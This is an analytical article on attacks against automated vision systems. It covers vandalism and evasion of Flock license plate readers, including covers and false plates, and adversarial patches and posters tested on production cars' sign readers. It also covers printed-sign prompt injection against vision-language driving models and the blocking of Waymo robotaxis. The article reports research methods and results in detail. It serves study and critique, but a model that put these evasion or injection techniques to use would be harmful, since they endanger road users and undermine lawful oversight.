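In the United States, most of the anger has been directed at Flock Safety, the country's largest supplier of plate readers. Its customers are mainly police departments, and its cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month in more than 6,000 communities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Estimates of the number of cameras range from about 110,000, on a volunteer-made map, to 175,000, on a private researcher's list. Opponents object that the network lets police reconstruct where people have driven. Some officers have used it to stalk former partners, and others have searched it for immigration enforcement without the local government's consent.

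Some protesters block cameras temporarily without damaging them. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke stands beside a Flock camera a few times a week and holds a yellow sign in front of it on the end of a roof rake. He got the idea from a man in Florida who used a pool skimmer (WYSO, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that residents of 36 states have vandalized or destroyed license plate readers. In Winona, Minnesota, someone sawed through the poles of all eight of the city's cameras and took the cameras. The police discovered that the cameras had recorded nothing for 24 hours only after a patrolling officer noticed one pole lying in the weeds and checked the other sites. They considered opposition to the cameras and the resale value of the parts as possible motives.

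*Law enforcement agencies report widespread ALPR vandalism* (Walsh, 2026) lists attacks on automated license plate readers (ALPRs) reported by seven other Minnesota agencies, including six each in Duluth and Edina. With Winona's eight, the total is about 27, and only one agency, in Faribault, had made an arrest. The volunteers' map shows 1,249 Flock cameras in Minnesota, so these attacks affected about 2% of them. London's figure was far higher, but TfL reported damage across one system, while Walsh had to collect cases from separate police departments.

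Suffolk, Virginia, had a similar series of attacks between April and October 2025. At first somebody only turned the cameras away from the road. Later the poles came down, and some cameras ended up on the interstate beneath a bridge, which could have killed a driver. Jeffrey Sovern, an Air Force engineer, pleaded not guilty to 25 charges, 13 of them felonies. SlashGear's *Air Force Engineer Charged In Alleged Flock Camera Destruction Spree* reports that police priced each camera at $800, each pole at $500 and each solar panel at $350. Thirteen full sets would cost $21,450 before labour. Supporters have given Sovern more than $15,000 for his case.

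City councils have probably switched off more cameras than vandals have. Between January and August 2026, 149 cities and counties cancelled or rejected Flock contracts or deactivated their cameras, according to Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*. *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* (de Boer, 2026) reports that the typical agency that publishes its camera count has 12. At 12 each, the 149 places would have about 1,800 cameras, but some rejected Flock before any were installed. Many cited privacy or the surrounding controversy, though Oberlin, Ohio, ended its contract because of a price increase. The vandalism may have added to the controversy, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the reports of police misuse.

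### How police found the suspects

People who attack plate readers often have to drive past one to reach their target. In Cobb County, Georgia, a camera photographed a white pickup truck and its plate shortly before the driver allegedly cut the camera's cable and knocked the camera down. Police traced the truck to a 20-year-old man, who they say confessed to destroying several cameras, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Kennesaw man charged with destroying Flock cameras in Cobb County*.

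In another case in the same county, someone fired projectiles that set several cameras on fire. FOX 5 Atlanta's *How police used Flock cameras to catch man accused of burning them* describes how investigators followed a grey 2013 Volkswagen through the camera network, then used its license plate data to find the suspect. He faces four counts of arson, among other charges.

Other cameras can record an attack even if the damaged one doesn't. A man suspected of wrecking at least three Flock cameras in Monterey County, California, appeared on nearby surveillance video. CBS News' *California man suspected of intentionally running over Flock Safety surveillance cameras* reports that his bail was $30,000, and KTVU's *California man accused of traveling 150 miles* reports thousands of dollars in damage.

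These cases overstate the risk of getting caught, because police can only explain how they identified a suspect in the cases they solved. Most of the Minnesota agencies had no suspect. Still, the Georgia arrests show why someone might want to defeat a plate reader without touching it.

### Hiding the plate instead of the camera

Damaging a camera stops it from recording any passing car until somebody repairs it. A driver who alters their own plate can evade every camera along a route without disabling any of them.

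In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues responded to Mikhailov and Trusov, who had suggested that someone might avoid tickets from traffic cameras with an adversarial licence plate, which has a computed pattern that software misreads. One advantage of such a plate is that it would still look normal to a police officer who pulled the car over for another reason. But Gilmer and colleagues argued that drivers would prefer something simpler. People can review the camera's photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can challenge the ticket in court, so a plate that a person can still read would gain the driver only a human review.

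But a retractable cover or fake mud hides the number from the reviewer as well. The paper also mentions clear sprays sold to make a plate look overexposed in photographs, but it does not test whether they work.

A false plate works even better for the driver, because the software and the reviewer both read it correctly but the number belongs to another car or to none. Unlike a plate with a computed pattern, which misleads only the software, a false plate also misleads people and can be made without any knowledge of machine learning. Harwood-Stamper was charged with using a false plate while driving as well as with damaging the London camera, although UKPOL's account doesn't connect the plate with avoiding payment of the charge.

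### When nobody reviews the picture

The argument about human review applies to cameras that issue tickets, because every ticket gives somebody a reason to look at the photograph. Flock's network mostly stores its readings for later searches. Spending five seconds checking each of its 20 billion monthly scans would take about 28 million hours a month, or roughly 170,000 people working full time, so nearly all the readings must go into the database unchecked.

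The police use that database heavily. De Boer reports that a USA TODAY analysis of records from more than 120 agencies found over 75 million searches between January 2023 and July 2026, involving nearly 4 million different plates. If a pattern makes the software misread one character of a plate, the car's movements are stored under another number, and an officer who searches for the real one won't find them. No reviewer corrects the mistake, because nothing prompts anyone to open the picture. A misread could therefore benefit the driver considerably, so that step of the 2018 argument fails here.

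The conclusion that drivers would prefer simpler methods is better supported. A cover or a false plate also keeps the real number out of the database, and again nobody checks. The computed pattern has an advantage only when a person looks at the plate. A police officer driving behind the car, for example, would notice mud or a cover but might overlook the pattern. A well-made false plate would also pass that inspection, unless the officer looked up the number and found that it belonged to a different kind of car.

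Plate readers also record more than the plate number. NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* explains that Flock's software notes a vehicle's make, model and colour, and that police can search its shared national database of images. The Cobb County investigators were already following a grey Volkswagen when they used plate data to find the suspect. A misread plate would have slowed that search, but they could still have picked out the car. These extra details limit the effect of covers and false plates as much as that of computed patterns.

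A network also gives the software many chances to read the plate correctly. If a pattern works at each camera with probability $q$, and the cameras' errors are independent, the chance of passing $n$ cameras without one correct reading is $q^n$. With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, that is about 12%. To have an even chance over 20 cameras, the driver would need a pattern that worked about 97% of the time at each. The errors would not be fully independent, because the cameras run similar software, so a pattern that fooled one might well fool most of the others. But distance, angle and light vary from camera to camera, and such variation defeated many of the early stop-sign patterns. A false plate doesn't have this problem, since its user wants the cameras to read it correctly.

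Misreads can also bring the police to the driver. Plate readers alert officers when a reading matches a wanted vehicle, and a California police department's analysis in 2024 found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent, according to WYSO. Even cameras that rarely misread plates can send more false alerts than true ones, because so few passing cars are wanted. For example, if 100 of every million cars are wanted and the cameras flag them all, but also mistake 245 of the others for wanted cars (about one in 4,000), then 71% of the alerts will be wrong.

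Joel Feder, a journalist at The Drive, had an encounter with police after Flock cameras wrongly flagged the Range Rover he was driving, according to Jalopnik. A driver using a computed pattern that caused unpredictable misreads would run the same risk at every camera, whereas a covered plate gives the software no number to match. People in the London and American cases above are accused of cutting down, burning, running over and blowing up cameras, and none is accused of using a computed pattern.

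## Adversarial patches tried on production cars (2019 to 2026)

Researchers have been printing computed patterns and driving production cars past them since at least 2019, though vandals have managed without such patterns. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), by Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues in Harman International's car-security unit, describes what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader.

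The team had no access to the car's software and used its own classifiers to compute patterns for speed limit signs. It expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on the car, so finding a few that did could have meant printing hundreds of full-size signs.

To avoid that, the team showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from different distances and angles, and ran the photos through a second classifier. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the positions from which it could read the clean sign. The team then chose by eye which ones to print. It had mostly restricted the patterns to shades of grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage.

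The car drove laps of a test track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours of changing light, while the team recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the reader, and these worked on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as successful if the reader reported the wrong speed they had chosen or froze for about a minute. They hadn't expected the freezes and couldn't explain them.

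The 40% covers only signs that had survived two rounds of selection, so a freshly computed pattern would probably do much worse. But the figure may also understate the effect, because the team counted an attack as a failure if the sign reader ignored the sign, and missing a new speed limit might also matter to a driver.

The team tested clean signs alongside the altered ones, but none with random grey blotches, a plain cover or ordinary graffiti. A wrong speed is still fairly good evidence that the computed pattern caused the misreading, because a random smudge would seldom produce the speed the team wanted. The freezes are harder to interpret, because perhaps any badly marked sign, including a muddy one, would have frozen that sign reader.

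In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested altered 40 km/h signs on a 2021 car whose make they didn't name. The car normally displayed the limit after passing the sign. It did not display 40 when the sign carried a pattern meant to hide it or one meant to make the car misread it. The comparison was again a clean sign. Since a missing "40" counted as success, covering the sign with a bag would presumably have counted too. The paper gives no success rate for the car, and Wang and colleagues, who asked the team, report that it tried each attack only once.

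### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues presented a much larger test at a security conference in February 2025. They chose three published hiding attacks that had worked on models other than the ones used to compute them: RP2, the sticker method of 2017 and 2018; SIB, from a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues; and FTE, Jia and colleagues' method.

None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases (63.5% in the original paper), SIB in 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

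The group computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which are public stand-ins for the cars' software. They altered a stop sign and a 25 mph sign for each combination of attack and model, making 12 signs in total.

The four cars were among these five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper doesn't disclose which four were tested or which car produced which result. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, for a total of five sign-reading functions. Six patterns for each function gave 30 combinations.

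The group tested them on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. It made three runs for each combination. An attack succeeded if the display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that worked, out of 6 | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
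| 1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, two worked on every run and the rest never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The two were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. When the group swapped the surrogate models, both attacks failed on the same car. FTE failed on every run, although it had the best record on unfamiliar models and was the only one of the three attacks with a reported success on a real car.

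In the original papers, the attacks succeeded in 51.6% of cases on average when moved to an unfamiliar model. That figure is higher than 6.67% partly because the papers generally counted frames, while Wang's group counted whole approaches to the sign. A pattern that hides the sign in half the frames scores 50% by the first method and may well score zero by the second.

Each combination was also tested only three times. A patch that works on 60% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, so three failures don't prove much about any one combination. The failures are far more convincing together. If each of the 28 failed combinations worked on 10% of approaches, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be about 1 in 7,000.

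The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure includes all the cars sold by five brands, while the group tested one model from each of four brands.

Two of the 14 signs were clean and the other 12 carried computed patterns, so this study also didn't test a plain cover, a random pattern or ordinary graffiti. That leaves open whether a cruder alteration would have worked in the 28 cases where the computed patterns failed, as a strip of tape might have on an older camera like the one McAfee tested.

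No firm conclusion is possible about what hid the sign in the two successes. RP2 had worked on unfamiliar academic models in only 18.9% of cases, yet it worked every time on this car. That suggests the car's stop-sign reader was unusually fragile, and meaningless blotches of the same size might have defeated it too. But it still recognized the sign with the other four patterns, so it could tolerate at least some marks.

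### How memory for signs changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

On every run, three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. They began displaying a speed limit as they passed the empty spot, and kept displaying a stop sign until they had passed it. Software that only tracks an object from frame to frame usually drops it within three seconds, so these cars had evidently stored the sign with its position and kept it until it was no longer needed.

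Suppose that a car has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it, and that a patch succeeds at each moment with probability $p$. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, since a single detection puts the sign into memory. If the moments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^{\,n}$$

An appearing attack needs only one success. It fails only if the patch fails at every moment, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, so

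$$P_{\text{appearing}} = 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

For $n = 10$, the results are:

| Success at each moment ($p$) | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A patch that hides a sign nine times out of ten therefore fails on about two approaches in three, while a patch that makes a nonexistent sign appear one time in ten succeeds on about two in three. To succeed on half of approaches, a hiding patch would need $p$ of about 93% and an appearing patch about 7%.

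Assuming independence is not very realistic, because the print, the light and the car's software stay the same throughout an approach. A patch that has just worked will probably work again a tenth of a second later. If the moments were perfectly linked, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability $p$, so the true chance for a hiding attack probably lies between $p^n$ and $p$. Strong links between moments may also partly explain why every combination on the four cars worked either three times or never.

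The number of moments depends on speed. If the camera can read a sign over a distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and storing the sign takes a time $t$, then

$$n=\frac{d}{v\,t}$$

At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The rooftop tests therefore gave the cars roughly six times as many chances to detect the sign as they would get in ordinary traffic. Wang's group drove slowly because of the structure's speed limit, but this made the sign harder to hide, so some of the failed patches might do better on a road.

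Wang and colleagues reassessed the published attacks using a more detailed version of these formulas, in which $p$ varies with distance. They printed the patterns and tested them outdoors on the same models used to compute them, which is the easiest case for an attacker. RP2 hid a stop sign in practically every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of keeping the sign out of a car's memory was only 6.6%. For SIB's hiding attack, the same two figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. On six models not used to compute its patterns, SIB had an estimated 12.4% chance of hiding a sign and a 64.2% chance of making one appear. These estimated chances assume typical speeds and a range of storage times, and the group didn't confirm them on cars.

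They may also understate the danger of hiding attacks, because the distance at which the car first detects the sign matters as much as whether it detects it at all. If a patch hides a stop sign until the car is 10 metres away, the car then detects the sign, the display shows it, and the test records a failed attack. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it would still enter the intersection if it relied on its camera to stop.

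Wang and colleagues believe memory may be a major reason for the 28 failures, but their results only partly support this. Car 1 had no lasting memory yet resisted all six patterns, and the only car that was fooled, by two patterns, did remember signs. If Car 1 displayed a sign even briefly before reaching it, the attack probably counted as a failure, so the comparison with the other cars is imperfect. Most of the patterns probably didn't suit the cars' software, and memory would probably have defeated some of the rest.

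Memory does not help against an opaque cover that is in place before the car arrives. A bag hides the sign at every moment, so $p = 1$ and $p^n = 1$ for any $n$. Covering the sign after the car has detected it would not work against three of the cars in the parked-car experiment, which remembered a sign shown for one second.

### Posters that cars read as signs

The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) describes an appearing attack called DiffSign. Two members of Wang's group worked on it, so the two studies are not fully independent.

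DiffSign uses a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's starting point until YOLO v5 detects a particular road sign in the picture. The program also keeps the picture close to a description of something else, such as a ghost, and discourages recognizable features of the sign, such as the word "STOP". The result is meant to pass for graffiti or an advertisement.

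Ma's group printed the pictures as 60-centimetre-square posters and drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and, in tests of one of the cars, a warning of children crossing. The poster stood either straight ahead or off to the side. The group made ten passes for each arrangement, moving the car away between passes to clear the car's memory. A passenger in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of passes.

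This contrasts sharply with the 6.67% for hiding attacks. Memory explains part of the difference, but the pictures also carried over much better to unfamiliar software. On eight public detectors, DiffSign averaged 82.7% in computer-composed scenes, while SIB's appearing attack averaged 17.0%. DiffSign's weakest outdoor result was for the false stop sign at night, which a detector reported in 47.8% of frames. Even at that rate, ten independent chances to detect the sign would give a success rate above 99%. Ma and colleagues also expect the attack to work at night on cars with memory, but they didn't drive the production cars after dark.

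The group didn't show the cars random pictures or ordinary graffiti for comparison, but it did run a useful test on public software. When it removed the part of the calculation that targets the detector, the generated pictures passed for a stop sign in 0.9% of cases and for a speed limit in 0.3%, so an arbitrary picture is unlikely to fool those detectors, at least. This test is close to the random-pattern control that the other sign studies lack. But the group didn't show the same pictures to the two cars, so it can't rule out that their sign readers are easier to fool.

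An appearing attack should be compared with its crude alternative, a copy of a real sign in the wrong place, rather than with a plain cover. Wang and colleagues had in effect already tested this, because their clean stop and speed limit signs stood on a parking roof where no sign belonged. The cars displayed those signs on every run, so an ordinary sign does at least as well as DiffSign's 97%, with no computation.

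The computation makes the sign harder for people to recognize but doesn't fully disguise it. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that DiffSign's picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a driver might find the poster odd enough to report even without knowing what it was for.

### From a changed display to a changed journey

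Ma and colleagues also report that DiffSign caused emergency stops, but only in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, and never stopped for the older attacks in the comparison. The group attributes the difference to the distance at which the car recognized each pattern. It recognized SIB's only when it was too close to react in time, but recognized DiffSign's from much further away.

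On the production cars, all four teams measured what the sign reader reported. Morgulis and colleagues read it from the car's data network, and the others watched the display. None showed a production car braking, speeding up or running a stop sign because of a computed pattern. McAfee's car did accelerate, but in response to a strip of tape and at the driver's command. Thatcham's warning about cruise control that follows detected limits would also apply to a false 5 km/h sign, but a wrong number on the dashboard doesn't show that the car would brake.

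*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of what it should have found, but could still fail to change the behaviour of a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. The paper therefore argues for testing on real hardware that responds to what its cameras record.

Some newer driving software uses an end-to-end planner, a network that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car, so it has no separate sign reader to fool. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. Those percentages would fit a rise from one collision in six to two in six, so they may be based on very few cases.

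In a larger set of drives, which gives firmer evidence, the share of cases in which a planner called DiffusionDrive came within a dangerously short time of a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In the single-drive test, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. Unlike the display tests, this experiment measured planned driving directly, but on a benchmark rather than in a moving car.

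### Printed words and vision-language models

Driving systems built on vision-language models can read text, so an attacker can try to use a sign to tell the car what to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to design such signs. It searches for effective wording, then for the colour, font, size and position that make the model most likely to follow the instruction. Like RP2, it looks for one design that works across many pictures.

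The signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about a road scene before choosing what to do. The best result on a real robotic vehicle was at least 87%. None of the experiments used a production car. The method also assumes that the attacker can query the model beforehand and knows the developer's standing instructions to it, which is access and knowledge that a low-tech attacker would lack.

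Burbano and colleagues include a crude comparison, though only as an illustration. In a scene with pedestrians crossing, someone held up a sign reading "Go Onward", and DriveLM correctly decided to stop. A "Proceed" sign also failed, but when the team slightly changed its colours, DriveLM chose to drive on.

The wording was the same in the last two cases, so appearance clearly mattered. But these are single examples, and a person could try several colours without an optimization program. To find out what the program adds, the team would have to compare optimized signs with handmade ones across many scenes.

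*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Handwritten text had much the same effect as text added by computer, which suggests that handwriting may be enough for an attack. By contrast, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing text attacks work poorly when physical conditions vary. The two findings are compatible, since making a model misname an object is probably easier than making it take one particular action as its viewpoint changes.

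The effect on a robotaxi would also depend on the instruction. Waymo's validation layer should block a path through pedestrians, whatever sign the car's vision-language model reads, but it would be much less likely to block a stop. If printed words work on such a car at all, "stop" or "road closed" therefore seems more likely to succeed than "proceed".

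## Blocked cars and trapped passengers (2024 to 2026)

People can stop a robotaxi without using a printed sign. On a Saturday evening in September 2024, groups of people, some masked, tagged three Waymos with graffiti in San Francisco's Mission district within an hour and a half while others filmed. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024) describes a video of one attack, in which a passenger sits in the front seat holding a dog and checks the time. Waymo reported all three attacks to the police that day, but the police had named no suspects when the video spread.

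The passenger looked bored rather than frightened, but could not drive away. Over the next two years, people blocked robotaxis in larger numbers, and some passengers were much more upset.

### A charging lot and a dead-end street

In Santa Monica, neighbours of a Waymo charging lot used traffic cones, their own vehicles and their bodies to block the cars. The cone campaigners of 2023 had to cycle around San Francisco looking for cars, but cars keep returning to a charging lot, and one blocked entrance can idle many of them. A car on its way to or from a charger is usually empty, though, so a blockade there is less likely to trap a passenger than one on an ordinary street.

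Waymo also has fewer ways to respond to interference at a charging lot. When protesters burned some of its cars in Los Angeles, it could keep the others out of the district, but it can't avoid a charging lot unless it can charge its cars elsewhere.

In October 2025, people in San Francisco ordered rides to one dead-end street near Coit Tower as a prank, and about 50 robotaxis came. The prank used no obstacles. Its organizer, Riley Walz, has done similar projects. Hoodline (2025) mentions a phone he fixed to a pole in the Mission District, which runs around the clock and identifies songs playing in the street.

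The prank resembled a denial-of-service attack on a website, in which an attacker sends more ordinary requests than the site can handle. Ordering a ride is normal use of the app, so there was no reason to refuse any single request. Two months later, 829 Waymos drove in the part of the city affected by a power cut, and 50 cars would be about 6% of a fleet that size. Waymo should find this easier to prevent than most kinds of interference, because its dispatch software tracks where every car is going and could limit how many head for one street, though that would not stop a person from standing in front of a car.

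### Six minutes in January 2026

In January 2026 a man attacked a Waymo in San Francisco with passengers inside, and the car stayed where it was for about six minutes. The passengers wanted it to leave, but Waymo will not move a car when someone is close by.

The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* describes the man as very angry and hostile to robots. It argues that the case is more about the social and cultural side of driving than the mechanics. A taxi driver might have noticed the man's anger before he reached the car and reversed, changed lanes or talked to him. The driver might also have made things worse or become the target. But the passengers would at least have had someone in the car who understood what was happening and could act.

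Faster remote assistance would probably have made little difference, because the car wasn't stopped by uncertainty that a remote worker could resolve. Many traffic delays last six minutes or more, but six minutes must feel very different to passengers who don't know when the man outside will stop or whether he will get in.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026. By late November, the company had linked one man to at least 30 attacks on its cars there. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes press coverage of the police report, which describes a man who stopped his silver Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, placed cones from his trunk around it and then threw eggs at it, sometimes from his driver's seat.

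The man occasionally drove off and left the cones in place, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives two explanations for the method, that the software treats cones as marking a space it must not enter and that the cones obstruct the cameras. The abandoned cones help separate the two, because a cone standing on the road covers very little of a robotaxi's view, so the first explanation fits much better. If the cones kept holding a car after the Corolla left, when a human driver would have got out and moved one, they worked much like the ring of road markings that James Bridle drew in 2017.

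A Waymo investigator reported seven of the incidents to the Denver police, and Tangermann dates all seven to October. The police have photographs and video of the man, and they traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers. But he was still unidentified in early December, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Several outlets guess that he is a driver who fears for his income. The leased car makes that plausible, but he has not explained himself publicly.

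#### What the eggs cost

Published accounts differ on the cost. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000, while Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* give about $2,000 "so far". Only HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a short summary of another outlet's story, reports a cost per incident, at about $800 for cleaning and up to $2,000 including downtime and labour.

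At $800 each, the seven attacks that Waymo reported would alone have cost $5,600, so the $800 figure and the total of about $2,000 can't both be right. The total has more support. Spread over 30 incidents, it comes to about $67 per car, which seems low for the professional cleaning that Waymo says every car needed. It may cover only the seven reported attacks, at about $286 each.

Lost fares may have cost more than the cleaning. A Waymo gives about 19 rides a day on average, so at an assumed fare of $20, taking 30 cars off the road for half a day each would lose the company about $5,700. The loss would be smaller if the new Denver service is less busy than average, which it may well be. Waymo has more than 100 vehicles in the city, and one man's egg-throwing has done little harm to the business, whether measured by cleaning costs or lost fares.

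#### Whether it was a crime

Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney in Denver, decided that criminal charges were not appropriate and called the case a civil matter. Tangermann reports that Matt Jablow, the office's spokesman, told The Denver Post that prosecutors saw no crime because the eggs had not damaged anything.

The office then softened its position without reversing it. Jablow told the news site Denverite that prosecutors were collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. On December 3, Stumpf reported that officials were still investigating whether he had committed a crime, and nobody had charged him.

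The dispute is over whether egg that washes off counts as damage. HeadTopics reports that Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks the cleaning costs probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief if prosecutors can prove the man knowingly caused them. But the man also boxed in cars that might have had people inside, which is more worrying and isn't reflected in the cleaning costs.

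San Francisco's District Attorney was much tougher in August 2025 on the man accused of putting a cone on one Waymo's sensor dome and caving in another's windscreen, and planned to ask the court to hold him until trial as a risk to public safety. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* adds that he was already on bail or conditional release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. The difference may be due more to the facts of the cases than to the two cities' laws, since he had allegedly broken expensive parts and the police knew who he was.

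### Whether the car should drive away

Jeff Hunley was riding in a Waymo towards Denver's Union Station when the man with the cones egged it. Hunley filmed the attack on his phone. He was "more shocked than scared", according to Attack of the Fanboy, and felt safe inside the car. He didn't think the man had noticed him. The passengers in San Francisco in January, by contrast, were stuck next to the man outside their car because of the rule that protected him.

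Waymo's caution is well justified because the person in front of the car may be a bystander. A taxi driver who panics and drives through makes that choice once and is held responsible for it afterwards, while Waymo would have to program that choice into its whole fleet without knowing who will be in front of the car.

Three probabilities matter here. Let $q$ be the chance that a person whom the software takes for an attacker really is one. Let $h$ be the chance that a real attack seriously injures a passenger if the car waits, and $r$ the chance that moving seriously injures somebody outside. If both injuries count equally, and moving always gets the passenger to safety, the car should move only when

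$$q\,h>r.$$

Real attacks are rare, which keeps $q$ low. Waymo gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, an article in Ukrainian. Suppose that on one ride in 20, somebody stands close in front of the car for a harmless reason, such as loading luggage or directing traffic. If the software mistakes one in a thousand of these people for an attacker, it will raise 25 false alarms a week. If there are also five real attacks a week and the software detects them all, $q$ is 5 in 30, or one in six. Waiting would then have to be more than six times as dangerous as moving for an exception to make sense. Apart from the number of rides, these figures are invented, but they show how false alarms can outnumber real attacks even when the error rate is small.

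Thrown eggs clearly don't meet that threshold, but a fire or a gun might, because a passenger can't safely wait for either to go away.

A button for passengers would raise $q$, because the car would move only after someone inside reported an attack. It would also let any passenger send the car towards people. An impatient rider might press it at a crowded crosswalk, and a suspect might press it during a police stop.

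People outside could exploit an exception too, by faking an attack to make a car leave, or by staging an injury when it moved and claiming compensation. The software could also make mistakes. GSMinfo reports that police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it calls support. If the software classified banging on the glass as an attack, the car might drive away from an officer who was trying to clear a junction.

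An exception could deter some harassment because, as in the crossing game, a little doubt about whether the car will stay put gives people a reason to keep clear. But it wouldn't have freed a car in Denver while the Corolla was blocking it, because no rule about people would let the software drive through a parked car.

A narrower change looks easier to defend. When a passenger reports an attack and the attacker is beside or behind the car, the software could let the car accept a smaller gap than usual and leave along a clear path, without driving towards anyone. The attacker could still run or fall into the car's path, and the change wouldn't help if someone stayed in front of the bumper. Waymo doesn't publish the gaps its cars accept, so its cars may already do some of this.

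### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis stalled in far larger numbers than in any of the protests, although nobody was interfering with them.

Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But they also sent staff what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" of requests to confirm that they could go, and cars waited in the road for answers.

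Such a queue can grow quickly even when the overload is small. Suppose requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and staff can answer them at a lower rate $\mu$. After a time $t$, the backlog is $(\lambda-\mu)t$, and a car that asks at that moment has to wait for

$$W=\frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}.$$

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later. If each request took an agent one minute, they could answer 70 a minute. At 77 requests a minute, 10% over capacity, the wait would reach three minutes after half an hour, which is longer than the two minutes at which California counts a stoppage. At 140 a minute, the wait would reach half an hour in the same time. The real rates that evening are not public, and this calculation leaves out the extra requests a backlog can generate when a car waiting in a junction causes the cars behind it to request help too.

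#### Blocked junctions and delayed crews

GSMinfo summarizes an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which reviewed hundreds of pages of city records. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven more blocked the road at Alamo Square. Calls to 911 rose by 40%, presumably mostly because of the power cut. Meanwhile, dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the calls.

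The mayor, Daniel Lurie, was also trying to reach Waymo. At 5:46 pm he texted its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. He sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 pm. Mawakana did not tell Lurie until 8:24 pm that the places he had listed were clear. She wrote that her staff had cleared them before 7 pm, and apologized that nobody had let him know.

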